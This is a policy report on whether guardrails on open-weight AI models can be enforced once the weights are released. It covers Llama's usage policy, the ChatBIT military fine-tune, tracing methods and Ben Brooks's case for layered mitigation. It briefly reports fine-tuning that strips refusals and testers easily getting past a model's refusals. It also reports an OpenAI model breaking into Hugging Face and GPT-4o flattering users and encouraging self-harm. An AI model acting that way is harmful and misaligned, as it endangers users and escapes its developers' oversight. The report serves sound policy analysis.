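# Guardrails on open-weight AI models: whether they can be enforced after release, and the case for layered mitigation

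## Open weights, guardrails and who can apply them

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. They determine how it behaves, because it calculates every answer from them and the user's words. A large model has a great many weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model of the 3-trillion-parameter class (a parameter here is a weight), according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). Moonshot released the weights online in November 2026, and anyone with enough hardware can now run the model without asking the company.

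A guardrail is any measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm. It may be a rule, training that makes the model refuse certain requests, or a separate program that blocks them. Many of the guardrails on the best-known models work only while the developer controls access, and a developer who publishes the weights gives up that control. People disagree about whether the remaining measures are enough. Ben Brooks, for one, argues that safety depends on layers of mitigation run by many parties.

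### What a download allows

A closed model such as Claude runs on computers operated by the developer or a partner, and users send it text and receive answers without having the model's files. People who download an open-weight model do have the files. They can run the model on their own machines, offline if they like, without anyone else seeing the questions or answers. They can also share copies and examine the model's internals, which some safety research requires. And they can change the model, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, but the same technique can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse requests.

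People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how much developers release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, none of which came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The distinction matters less for guardrails, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

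Open weights have substantial benefits. Firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, researchers can study a model's internals, and people can build tools that no large company would bother to sell, such as speech models for te reo Māori or a crop-disease checker that works on a phone with no signal. Open weights also help defenders against cyberattacks. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the platform investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American ones had refused to analyse some of the malicious code (Hall, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Scientific American).

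In late 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months in general ability and perhaps half a year in hacking. The latest dated estimate is from Raschka (2026), who in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* took each open model's score on a composite index and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates run as high as a year, and much of the variation comes from when and how the gap was measured. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give six to twelve months, based on work from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI measured an average of four months on its general index in May 2026, but in October its researcher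 Barry found a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on benchmarks whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones, so an index that relies on public tests may make open models look closer than they are. All these comparisons use released models, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

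### One request, two routes

Take a person who wants a program that steals passwords, and suppose that they first ask a closed service.

The service's guardrails start with the account. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has begun to ask some users for government identity documents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). It also gives verified security professionals one of three tiers of access, with fewer interruptions from its cyber safeguards. The request then passes through an input filter. A filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes filters that are versions of Claude, each set up to detect one kind of violation. If a filter detects a likely attempt to make malware, the service can add instructions that steer the model's reply or,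 in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

If a request gets past the input filter, the model may still refuse it because it has been trained to decline harmful requests. If the model answers anyway, an output filter can catch the text before the user sees it. OpenAI describes similar layers for its models, and says it continues to detect and disrupt threats after the conversation ends.

That later work catches misuse that isn't evident from any single message. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges, then searches the summaries for signs of misuse across a whole account, and the final step is a ban. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The total gives an idea of how much enforcement goes on, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests were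 stopped, because accounts can be banned for many kinds of breach, including use from regions that Anthropic does not serve.

Guardrails on a closed service can also fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that attackers still get around developers' safeguards at a high rate.

If the same person runs a downloaded copy, there is no account, so nobody checks who they are and nobody can ban them. The filters run only if the person installs them, and someone trying to steal passwords has no reason to. Nobody monitors what happens on a private machine. Of the six steps, only the trained refusal remains, and whoever holds the weights can train that away too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that safeguards barely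 hindered its tests of leading open-weight models on hacking tasks. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but the testers got past its refusals with little effort.

Many people use open-weight models in a way that falls between these two routes. They download nothing and instead go through a deployer, a person or firm that builds a model into a product or service. Hall reports that seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models, were Chinese and open-weight. A deployer can restore nearly every guardrail the closed service had, from account checks to bans. The deployer or its regulator decides whether to do so, and the model's developer has no say in practice.

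### Where guardrails sit

It helps to sort guardrails by location, because the location decides who can apply them and what release does to them.

| Location | Examples | Who applies it | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract | Licence terms; a usage policy, meaning a list of forbidden uses | The developer, if necessary in court | The terms still exist, but the developer must find the offender first |
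| The weights | Refusal training; training meant to resist later changes; leaving dangerous material out of the training data | The developer, before release | Goes wherever the copy goes; the holder can try to undo it |
| Software around the model | Filters, account checks, monitoring | Whoever runs the model | Works only where that operator keeps it on |
| Hosts and computing providers | Takedowns, approval before download, customer checks | Model-sharing platforms and cloud companies | Reaches their customers and misses private copies |
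| The outside world | Screening of DNA orders, stronger network defences | Suppliers, software makers, public bodies | Still works, though it may have more to stop |

A host is a platform that stores models and distributes them to the public, such as Hugging Face or China's ModelScope. Hosts and the cloud companies that rent out computing power matter even though a user can run a private copy. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press argued in August 2026 that ordinary companies and users would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, and that American law can reach all of those.

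The row for the weights needs a qualification. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed attempt to adapt risk management to open releases, describes safety training as the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. This is notable because the safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the open-weight GLM models. Taken literally, the claim goes too far, because the same framework rates the filtering of training data among the most durable defences available, since nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. The claim does accurately describe the request above, where every check outside the weights stopped applying.

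### What the developer loses

A developer who publishes weights gives up the power to recall the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A host can take down a model's page, and that makes the model harder to find, but the copies already on people's disks stay there. A fix for a flaw has the same trouble in reverse, since it helps only the users who choose to install it. (What is a loss to the developer can be a gain to the customer. AISI counts it among the benefits of open weights that a provider cannot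 change or withdraw a model on which someone has come to rely.)

Releasing a model's weights also ends central monitoring. The developer of a closed model sees the traffic, and can notice a new kind of abuse and trace it to an account. Without that view, the developer of an open-weight model must rely on indirect signs, such as altered versions on public platforms or the abuse that other companies see on comparable closed models. Tse and colleagues recommend using both but concede that they do not make up for the lost monitoring. Losing it also makes the debate harder to settle, because nobody has a good record of what people do with open-weight models, harmful or otherwise.

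The developer also loses control over changes to the model. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have versions fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. Some companies sell fine-tuning for closed models, and customers have used it to override safety training, but the company can inspect the job, refuse it or shut the account. Altered copies of an open-weight model spread as easily as the original, so once one person has disabled the safeguards, others can use that version.

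### Who is on the other side

How much these losses matter depends on who holds the weights, and three kinds of user call for separate treatment.

Ordinary deployers want a working product and mean no harm, so the main risk they pose is accidental. Fine-tuning on innocent data can weaken a model's refusals, and a deployer who does not test for this may never find out. These users will generally leave a filter on if it comes with the model, so guardrails that a determined person could remove in minutes still give them substantial protection.

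Casual misusers want something the guardrails block but have little skill or patience. Inconvenience deters some of them, but fewer once someone more skilled has removed a model's guardrails and posted the result, because downloading the altered version takes no more expertise than downloading the original. Tse and colleagues divide users more finely, into four tiers of technical means. Their main point is that altered models pass between tiers, so an ordinary user can soon have whatever a professional team can make.

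A skilled or state actor has engineers, money and perhaps its own data. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the only realistic aim is to make removing them harder, and this actor is the best equipped to overcome that difficulty. It may also be the only one able to alter the very largest models, because running and retraining them takes a great deal of computing power. Tse and colleagues therefore see the risk from altered frontier models as concentrated among well-resourced groups. This protection is temporary, since *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

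## Usage policies and licences: the case of Meta's Llama

The simplest guardrail a developer can attach to a set of weights is a written rule about what people may do with them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the usage policies of thirty developers and counted 127 different prohibitions. Developers who release their weights had 24.5 prohibitions on average, against 20 for closed developers. That is odd, since developers who release their weights are the least able to enforce their rules. One of Klyman's explanations is that a developer gives up little by adding a rule it can't enforce against individual users anyway.

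The best-documented test of such a policy concerns Llama, the family of open-weight models that Meta began releasing in 2023. Meta's policy prohibited military use, but researchers linked to China's military used a Llama model anyway. Meta opened Llama to the American military three days after the news came out.

### What the user agrees to

Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a person accepts the terms by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the model. They may copy, modify and share the model free of charge, but must obey the law and a separate usage policy that forms part of the agreement. Anyone who passes the model on must also pass on the agreement, so the rules formally apply to every copy.

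Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* begins its list of forbidden uses with violence, terrorism and the exploitation of children, and the user also promises not to let others use the model for such purposes. Some of the prohibitions affect ordinary businesses. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, for example, an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, because the policy rules out operating critical infrastructure.

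If a user breaks a rule, Meta may terminate the agreement, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Meta has no account to shut, so it has to rely on the offender to delete the files. If the offender doesn't, Meta has to sue in California, because the agreement gives the courts there exclusive jurisdiction.

Meta could sue a user who breaks the licence for breach of contract, copyright infringement, or both. The copyright claim would be that the licence was the user's permission to copy, so any copying after it ends is unauthorized. This claim would be much more useful than the contract claim, because copyright binds people who never agreed to the licence as well as those who did. But it works only if copyright protects model weights.

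### Four steps to a lawsuit

Before a court can consider either claim, Meta has to find out about the forbidden use, show that the model involved was Llama and identify the user, all of which are hard to do.

According to its FAQ, Meta cannot see users' inputs and outputs unless users send them to the company or publish them. The licence gives Meta no right to inspect anyone's machines. Meta depends on outsiders, such as journalists and security firms, to notice misuse, or on users to disclose it.

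Even when misuse comes to light, the evidence is often just a piece of output, such as a fraudulent email or malicious code, that many models could have written. Transformer's November 2024 article *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* mentions that the security company CrowdStrike suspected attackers of using Llama 2 in a break-in at a North American financial firm. A suspicion like this would not be enough to prove a breach of licence.

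Meta also may not know who is using Llama. A person can get the model from Meta, from one of the many companies that distribute it, or from someone who has posted an altered version. Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried the Llama 2 licence by 2024. Someone who downloads one of these models deals with the person who posted it and with the platform, and may never have contact with Meta.

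Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, are pessimistic about what American law would allow Meta to do even if it identified someone who had broken the licence. Copyright protects creative expression but not purely functional things. Weights are numbers that a training program produces and another program uses in a calculation, so a court could easily find them purely functional. Meta would then have no copyright to license, and its copyright claim would fail.

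The contract claim also has problems. A contract binds only its parties, and someone who received a copy with the agreement removed may never have seen the terms, let alone accepted them. Henderson and Lemley add that some American courts will not enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright law allows people to copy, because they hold that federal law overrides such promises. Other courts will enforce it, so the result could depend on where the case is heard. Henderson and Lemley expect little help from the federal laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks.

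Meta would also have difficulty recovering damages, because contract damages generally compensate for the claimant's own loss, and Meta gave the model away. If someone uses Llama to defraud pensioners, the pensioners bear the loss, but they have no contract with the fraudster to sue on. Meta could instead ask a court to order the fraudster to stop, but it would have no good way to check that a private copy had been deleted.

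### Proving where a model came from

Two techniques could help a developer show that a suspicious text, or a suspicious model, derives from its own release.

A model watermark is a hidden pattern that the developer builds into a model so that a test can later recognize the model's output. In text, the pattern can be a slight preference for some words over others, too faint for a reader to notice but detectable by a statistical test over a long enough passage. A closed service can add the pattern while it generates each reply. With an open-weight model, the preference has to be in the weights themselves, because the user could leave out a separate watermarking program.

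Because the watermark is in the weights, any change users make to them can affect it. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which current watermarks became undetectable after common modifications, including fine-tuning, merging two models and storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Deployers do all of these for innocent reasons, so a watermark can be lost without anyone trying to remove it. Some designs are more robust, but they still fail when someone trains a new model on the old one's outputs (distillation) or combines several kinds of change.

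Heritage inference is a statistical test of whether one model descends from another, and it can work even if the developers took no precautions. Because training normally starts from random numbers, models trained separately end up with weights that are not closely related, whereas a fine-tuned copy keeps strong traces of its parent. The test calculates how probable the observed resemblance would be if the two models had been trained independently. If that probability is tiny, one model almost certainly descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor.

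Comparing two particular models in this way takes little computing power, according to Casper and colleagues, but mapping all the models on a platform takes far more. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* models, so 10,000 models require about 50 million comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive in a day. The problem is much smaller for a single developer policing its own licence. Meta, for example, would only need to compare each new model with its own releases.

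The remaining limits do affect Meta. Existing tests of a model's origin mostly assume a single parent, but people now often blend several models into one. The tests also work poorly when a model has been distilled into one of a different design, or when users deliberately disguise its origin. They produce some false matches, which is a problem if the results are used to accuse someone. The usual comparison requires the suspect model's weights, which a person running a private copy has no reason to hand over. Newer methods are designed to work without them.

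Developers do not appear to use either technique much. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of tools for tracing a model's origin, although developers may use tools they don't report.

### ChatBIT

Neither technique was needed in the case that drew attention to Llama's policy, because the users named the model themselves.

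*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report of 1 November 2024, describes a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue. The resulting model, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions relevant to operational decisions. The researchers hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese aviation company on using Llama 2 in electronic warfare, and another paper on using Llama in police work.

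Llama's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorized and contrary to the policy.

Much of the work of enforcement was already done, because the researchers had publicly described the use, named the model and signed the paper. Meta would only have had to reach them in court, but a Californian judgment against a Chinese military institute would have had very little effect. Pomfret and Pang observed that Meta had limited ways to enforce its terms on a public model. Gizmodo's *Open Source Bites Back* went further and concluded that the company had no recourse at all.

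China's military may not have gained much from Llama. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not specify whether it was in service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's training data a drop in the ocean. Meta also dismissed the role of one outdated American model as irrelevant, given what China was spending on AI and how fast Chinese companies were releasing open models. Meta is an interested party, but the facts behind its remarks are fair enough. The episode is weak evidence that releasing Llama did serious harm, though it is good evidence that people can ignore a usage policy with impunity.

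Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had never relied on the policy to keep Llama away from China. In an essay that July, which Gizmodo quotes, he argued that even closing the models would not stop China from getting them, because China is good at espionage and a stolen model fits on a thumb drive.

### Three days later

On 4 November Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024) announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* and listed partners such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Another partner, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. In *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) remarked that the Chinese researchers had been doing more or less the same thing without permission. He also thought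 the announcement was probably not a response to Reuters, because so many partnerships could not be arranged in a couple of days.

Meta extended access to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom from late 2024. In September 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) announced access for France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and the institutions of the European Union. By then, according to Meta, American special operations forces were using a Llama-based system to write intelligence reports.

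Accounts differ on whether Meta changed its rule or made an exception to it. The Intercept described a policy change that ended a ban, while PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models* described an exception to the ban. The second account fits better with Meta's FAQ, in which the company invites government agencies and their partners to contact it about uses the policy prohibits, and promises to consider requests case by case.

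The policy failed as a fixed limit on military use for two unrelated reasons. First, the Chinese researchers ignored it, and nobody could stop them. Better tracing or a clear ruling on copyright would make that kind of defiance somewhat riskier, at least for people within reach of a court. Second, Meta relaxed the policy itself, and no watermark or court ruling would bear on that decision because Meta was entitled to make it. A company that writes a rule for its own product can relax the rule whenever its interests or views change. Meta is not unusual in this. Klyman notes that OpenAI reportedly deleted a line against "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. Even someone who approves of democratic countries' armed forces using Llama can conclude that a ban of this kind should not count for much in an assessment of a model's risks.

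### Enforcement on the record

In November 2024, Transformer asked Meta how it enforced Llama's terms and how often. Meta did not reply, and Transformer could find no public case of any developer of an open-weight model enforcing its policy.

Other developers have not been much more forthcoming. In a blog post that preceded his paper, Klyman (2024) reported on ten leading developers whose policies Stanford researchers had catalogued in 2023. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they did. Klyman's paper describes a later round of fourteen developers, in which disclosure looked better. Ten gave at least some general account of enforcement, and eight said whether users could appeal. Google was among them, and disclosed that it had taken no action under its policy for generative AI. Both groups include developers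 of closed models, who can at least shut accounts, so the figures probably overstate how much developers of open-weight models disclose.

Henderson and Lemley found in December 2024 that no model developer, open or closed, had sought damages or a court order over a breach of its terms. They don't attribute this to cost, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world. Developers also had plenty of suitable cases, since nearly all licences for open image generators forbid making sexual images of people without their consent, and a great many people have used the models to do so. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images, but the suit relied on California's consumer protection and competition law rather than on any licence.

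Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should forbid the harmful uses directly. A statute applies to people who never accepted any terms, a public prosecutor can enforce it without owning a copyright, and a company cannot waive it for a favoured customer. The authorities must still find the offender, which is as hard for them as for Meta when the model runs on a private machine.

Strict enforcement would also have drawbacks. Llama 2's policy prohibited operating heavy machinery where there was a risk of injury, and Klyman points out that Meta could plausibly have enforced this rule against a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. Safety researchers have similar worries, because testing a model's defences often means asking it for forbidden material. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to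 disproportionately enforce their policies against such work.

### Companies that follow the rules

Defenders of usage policies usually argue that most users are not criminals or foreign armies. Klyman expects companies to comply even with a policy that the developer never enforces, because they have assets to lose and risk-averse lawyers. Most individuals also do not want to make prohibited material, and a clear rule may deter some who would otherwise have drifted into making it.

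Some evidence supports this. Much of Meta's FAQ is useful only to readers who intend to comply. The policies for some Llama models withhold the versions that handle images as well as text from companies based in the European Union, and the FAQ explains at length that an American firm may let staff in its EU office work on them. Llama's use in defence also suggests that some companies comply. American contractors had always been able to download the model, but Scale AI released its military version, Defense Llama, after Meta had given permission. This is only one company, and Meyer notes that Meta was among its investors, so it had more reason than most to ask first.

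A usage policy that binds businesses is worth having. A bank or hospital that builds on Llama has a contractual reason to avoid prohibited uses, and may install filters to prevent them. But the policy adds little deterrent for people who intend to break the law anyway.

A list of forbidden uses can also lose the developer business customers, because, as Klyman observes, cautious corporate lawyers may steer their clients towards models with no restrictions. Meta has now dropped the list for at least one model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that forbids no particular uses. Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals, and quotes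 Amanda Brock, the head of the industry body OpenUK, who called the terms "markedly different from Llama". A military laboratory that built another ChatBIT on Muse Glimmer would not breach that licence, though it might break other laws.

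## Ben Brooks's argument for layers of mitigation

Ben Brooks, then a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, commented on Meta's decision to open Llama to the American military. He told IEEE Spectrum in November 2024 that many of the guardrails around such models are "fluid", and that safety and security depend on "layers of mitigation".

Brooks was talking about a usage policy, and "fluid" is a fair description of a rule that Meta wrote and later relaxed. It fits other guardrails less well. Announcing a new policy doesn't change the refusals in a model that people have already downloaded, and a DNA supplier's checks don't depend on the model developer's decisions. The Llama case therefore does little to support Brooks's second remark, which is about safety in general and which Brooks has argued for elsewhere.

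Brooks has worked for two companies with a direct interest in keeping open release legal. He headed public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, after similar work at Uber, Coinbase and Google's drone company Wing, according to the Berkman Klein Center. OpenUK's profile *Ben Brooks* lists him as the current head of public policy at Black Forest Labs, a German company that releases open-weight image models.

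### Four lines of defence

An early version of the argument appears in Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which was filed with a US government agency and names Brooks as the contact. It describes four lines of defence against misuse. First, the developer filters unsafe material out of the training data and fine-tunes the model to behave better. Second, deployers filter prompts and outputs. Third, users are subject to the law, including the law on fraud, hacking and defamation. Fourth, platforms such as social media companies can check where a picture came from before they recommend it.

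The filing also proposes a test for deciding whether a model needs restricting. A regulator would first assess the risk of catastrophic misuse, given what the model can realistically do. It would then measure how far all the technical and legal mitigations together reduce that risk, and ask whether the residual risk warrants further action. Comparing that risk with the risk from existing technologies could help. Finally, the regulator would weigh the harm a restriction would do to competition, transparency and security.

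Under this test, a developer's loss of control over a released model doesn't decide the outcome, because other parties may still reduce the risk enough. But a regulator could not apply the second step without a measurement of the four lines' combined effect. Stability AI asserts that together they provide an effective defence, but it gives no such measurement.

### The argument in full

Brooks set out the fuller case in 2025, in a May podcast interview, *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (Frazier, Brooks and Patja, 2025), and an August essay, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025). "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. His argument, taken from the interview and essay together, has five premises and a conclusion.

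1. Open models are easier to misuse and modify than closed ones, and it may be impossible to withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.
2. Managing these risks is a shared task. Developers can clean their training data and train refusals, and deployers can filter prompts and monitor activity. Beyond them, banks can block transactions, social media platforms can moderate content, security companies can fix vulnerabilities, and sellers of fertilizer or synthetic biology services can control the ingredients of weapons.
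3. Keeping open models behind the frontier concentrates power. Businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential technology from a handful of companies, without being able to inspect or adapt it. Brooks calls this "digital feudalism".
4. A restriction on a general-purpose technology therefore needs confident evidence. An estimate of how likely and how bad a harm would be is not enough if nobody has much confidence in the estimate.
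5. The evidence falls short. Brooks cites the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found experts divided on loss of control over AI and called AI's ultimate effect on the balance between cyberattackers and defenders unclear.
6. Regulators should therefore permit powerful open models by default. They should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce by cheaper means.

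Brooks concedes a good deal in the first premise. He even accepts that the access limits and filters at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower risk in several categories. He would also allow controls on technology designed for crime or with no other plausible use.

In the Lawfare interview, Brooks expresses some sympathy for people who would not build these models and for those who would release them all. He mainly argues against the companies and researchers in between, who would build the models but not openly release the best ones. He calls their view the "poor cousin theory of open source", because it tolerates open models only if they are small or well behind the frontier. He thinks it also postpones hard questions, such as who decides what risk is acceptable and what precautions a developer owes the public.

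Brooks's alternative starts with a government body that monitors AI capabilities, so that legislators do not have to react to each surprising release. If necessary, the law could require frontier developers to obtain a third-party evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute, and document why they decided to go ahead. He considers these duties fairly light and criticizes large technology companies for resisting similar ones. He also wants governments to find the gaps in existing law before they write new law, and to help build safeguards further down the supply chain on the assumption that capable open models will exist.

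### Rules that assume custody

Brooks's most specific complaint is about regulation that assumes developers keep control over their model files and who uses them. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and can shut accounts can manage licensing schemes, export controls and liability for other people's misuse, but a developer that has published its weights may be unable to comply. Because few policymakers call for an outright ban, the announcement of his Princeton seminar, *The Opportunity, Threat, and Shadow Regulation of Open Models in AI*, described rules that stifle open release in this way as "surreptitious".

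According to the essay, California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont have sought to codify or expand developers' liability for what third parties do with a model. Many such measures exempt models that are cheap or need little computing power to train. Brooks argues that this creates a cliff near the frontier, where an open developer whose model outgrows the exemption faces liability of unknown size and has no clear way to comply. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar point, and adds that rules penalizing open models would hand leadership in them to other countries.

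Brooks is right that these rules burden open developers more, but that doesn't mean the rules are badly designed. If a law requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, open developers fail to comply because they can't withdraw one, which is the problem that worries lawmakers. His argument about liability is stronger. Stability AI wanted courts to apply ordinary product liability principles and take account of the actual relationships between the parties. That would work well for a clinic that deploys an unsuitable chatbot, because the clinic chose the chatbot and can be located, but it would do little for someone harmed by an anonymous person with a private copy.

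### Concentrated power

The third premise became politically contested in July 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics rated "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Six days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, replied that the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety protect the largest companies from competitors.

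Then Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. OpenAI signed too, so it evidently thought it could worry about these models and still oppose limits on them. The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), makes a case close to Brooks's, with the emphasis on competition and on giving Americans control over the technology they rely on. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

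Brooks's worry about dependence is reasonable because customers gain privacy and stability by running a model themselves. He also argues that if American companies hold back, Chinese companies will release models instead, and those models will avoid subjects such as Taiwan.

But two of his own observations weaken the premise. The first is that frontier models are so expensive to train that perhaps only a few rich companies will be able to make them, and Brooks admits that those companies may share them only for a time. Open release spreads the use of a model much more than the ability to make the next one.

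The second comes from the interview, where he says that 99 per cent of deployers won't necessarily need a model at the very frontier. If so, a short delay before open release does them little harm. A delay of a few months for testing is far from feudalism. A permanent gap of a year or more would be closer to what Brooks fears, and harder to defend.

### The layers that release removes

The most obvious objection to the second premise is that open release removes the best layers. For that reason, the Centre for Future Generations warns in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* against simply carrying over arguments from open-source software. Brooks often does this, citing Linux and Android. The comparison works for competition and inspection but poorly for misuse. People who run Linux have good reason to install a security fix because the flaw endangers them, whereas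 someone who uses a model to attack others has no reason to install a safeguard.

Brooks concedes the loss but argues that other layers remain. Of the layers he lists, however, only the safeguards inside the weights and the barriers in the outside world still apply to someone with a private copy.

Brooks's current employer, Black Forest Labs, has tried to strengthen the first of these. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to put "layers of mitigation" into practice at a company where Brooks works. The company filters sexual material out of its training data, then fine-tunes its image models to suppress certain concepts. It gives deployers filters, and after release it looks for misuse and sends takedown requests.

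Before releasing five models in its FLUX.2 family, Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to try to make them produce sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with pictures attached, and human reviewers classified the results. It ran the same tests on other companies' open models so that Black Forest Labs could judge what its releases would add to the existing risk. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models. The fine-tuning alone had cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions of the same models.

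These are good results for the models as shipped, and they matter because many people will use a model without altering it. But the evaluation could not directly measure how well the safeguards hold up when someone modifies the model, so it does not resolve the main objection. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this limit and says only that it expects its safeguards to be harder to circumvent than other models'.

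The company also reports that standard moderation by deployers can nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities. Its licences for its most capable open models require filters. But it released the two smallest FLUX.2 models, which are among the easiest to run at home, under Apache 2.0, which has no such requirement.

The company says it aims to prevent "widespread misuse", which is sensible for abusive images. If safeguards stop most attempts, there are fewer victims, and platforms can take down some of the images that get through. But a single successful attempt to start a pandemic could be catastrophic. Brooks has worked largely with image models, where layers suit the problem well, and he needs a separate argument to extend his conclusion to biological weapons.

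### Layers nobody has built yet

The problem with the outer barriers is that some of them barely exist. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write that the risks of advanced open models, and the policies needed to reduce them, remain "largely unaddressed" even as governments promote open AI.

Brooks partly agrees. In 2025 he said that much more work was needed on downstream safeguards, and that the United States had not even analysed where its existing laws fall short. He also recalled that a previous British government had asked 12 or 13 regulators whether they had the authority and resources to deal with emerging AI risks, and that all but one said yes. That is encouraging about legal powers, but a regulator may have authority over an industry that still has no working safeguards.

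Brooks returned to the subject in a 2026 interview, a16z's *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*. (Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm known as a16z, led Black Forest Labs' $31 million seed round, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026).) He noted that publishing sexual images of people without their consent had become a federal crime in the United States only the year before. He meant this as an example of a gap that legislators can close with a targeted law. It also shows how long a layer can take to arrive, because Stable Diffusion had been public since 2022.

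Brooks answers the objection by saying that governments should build the missing layers. He doesn't say they must do so before developers release the models that make those layers necessary. The essay compares AI with fire, which people shared widely while they wrote fire codes and built fire trucks. But people used fire before they had fire codes, and many buildings burned before the codes were effective.

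### From "negligible" to "meaningful"

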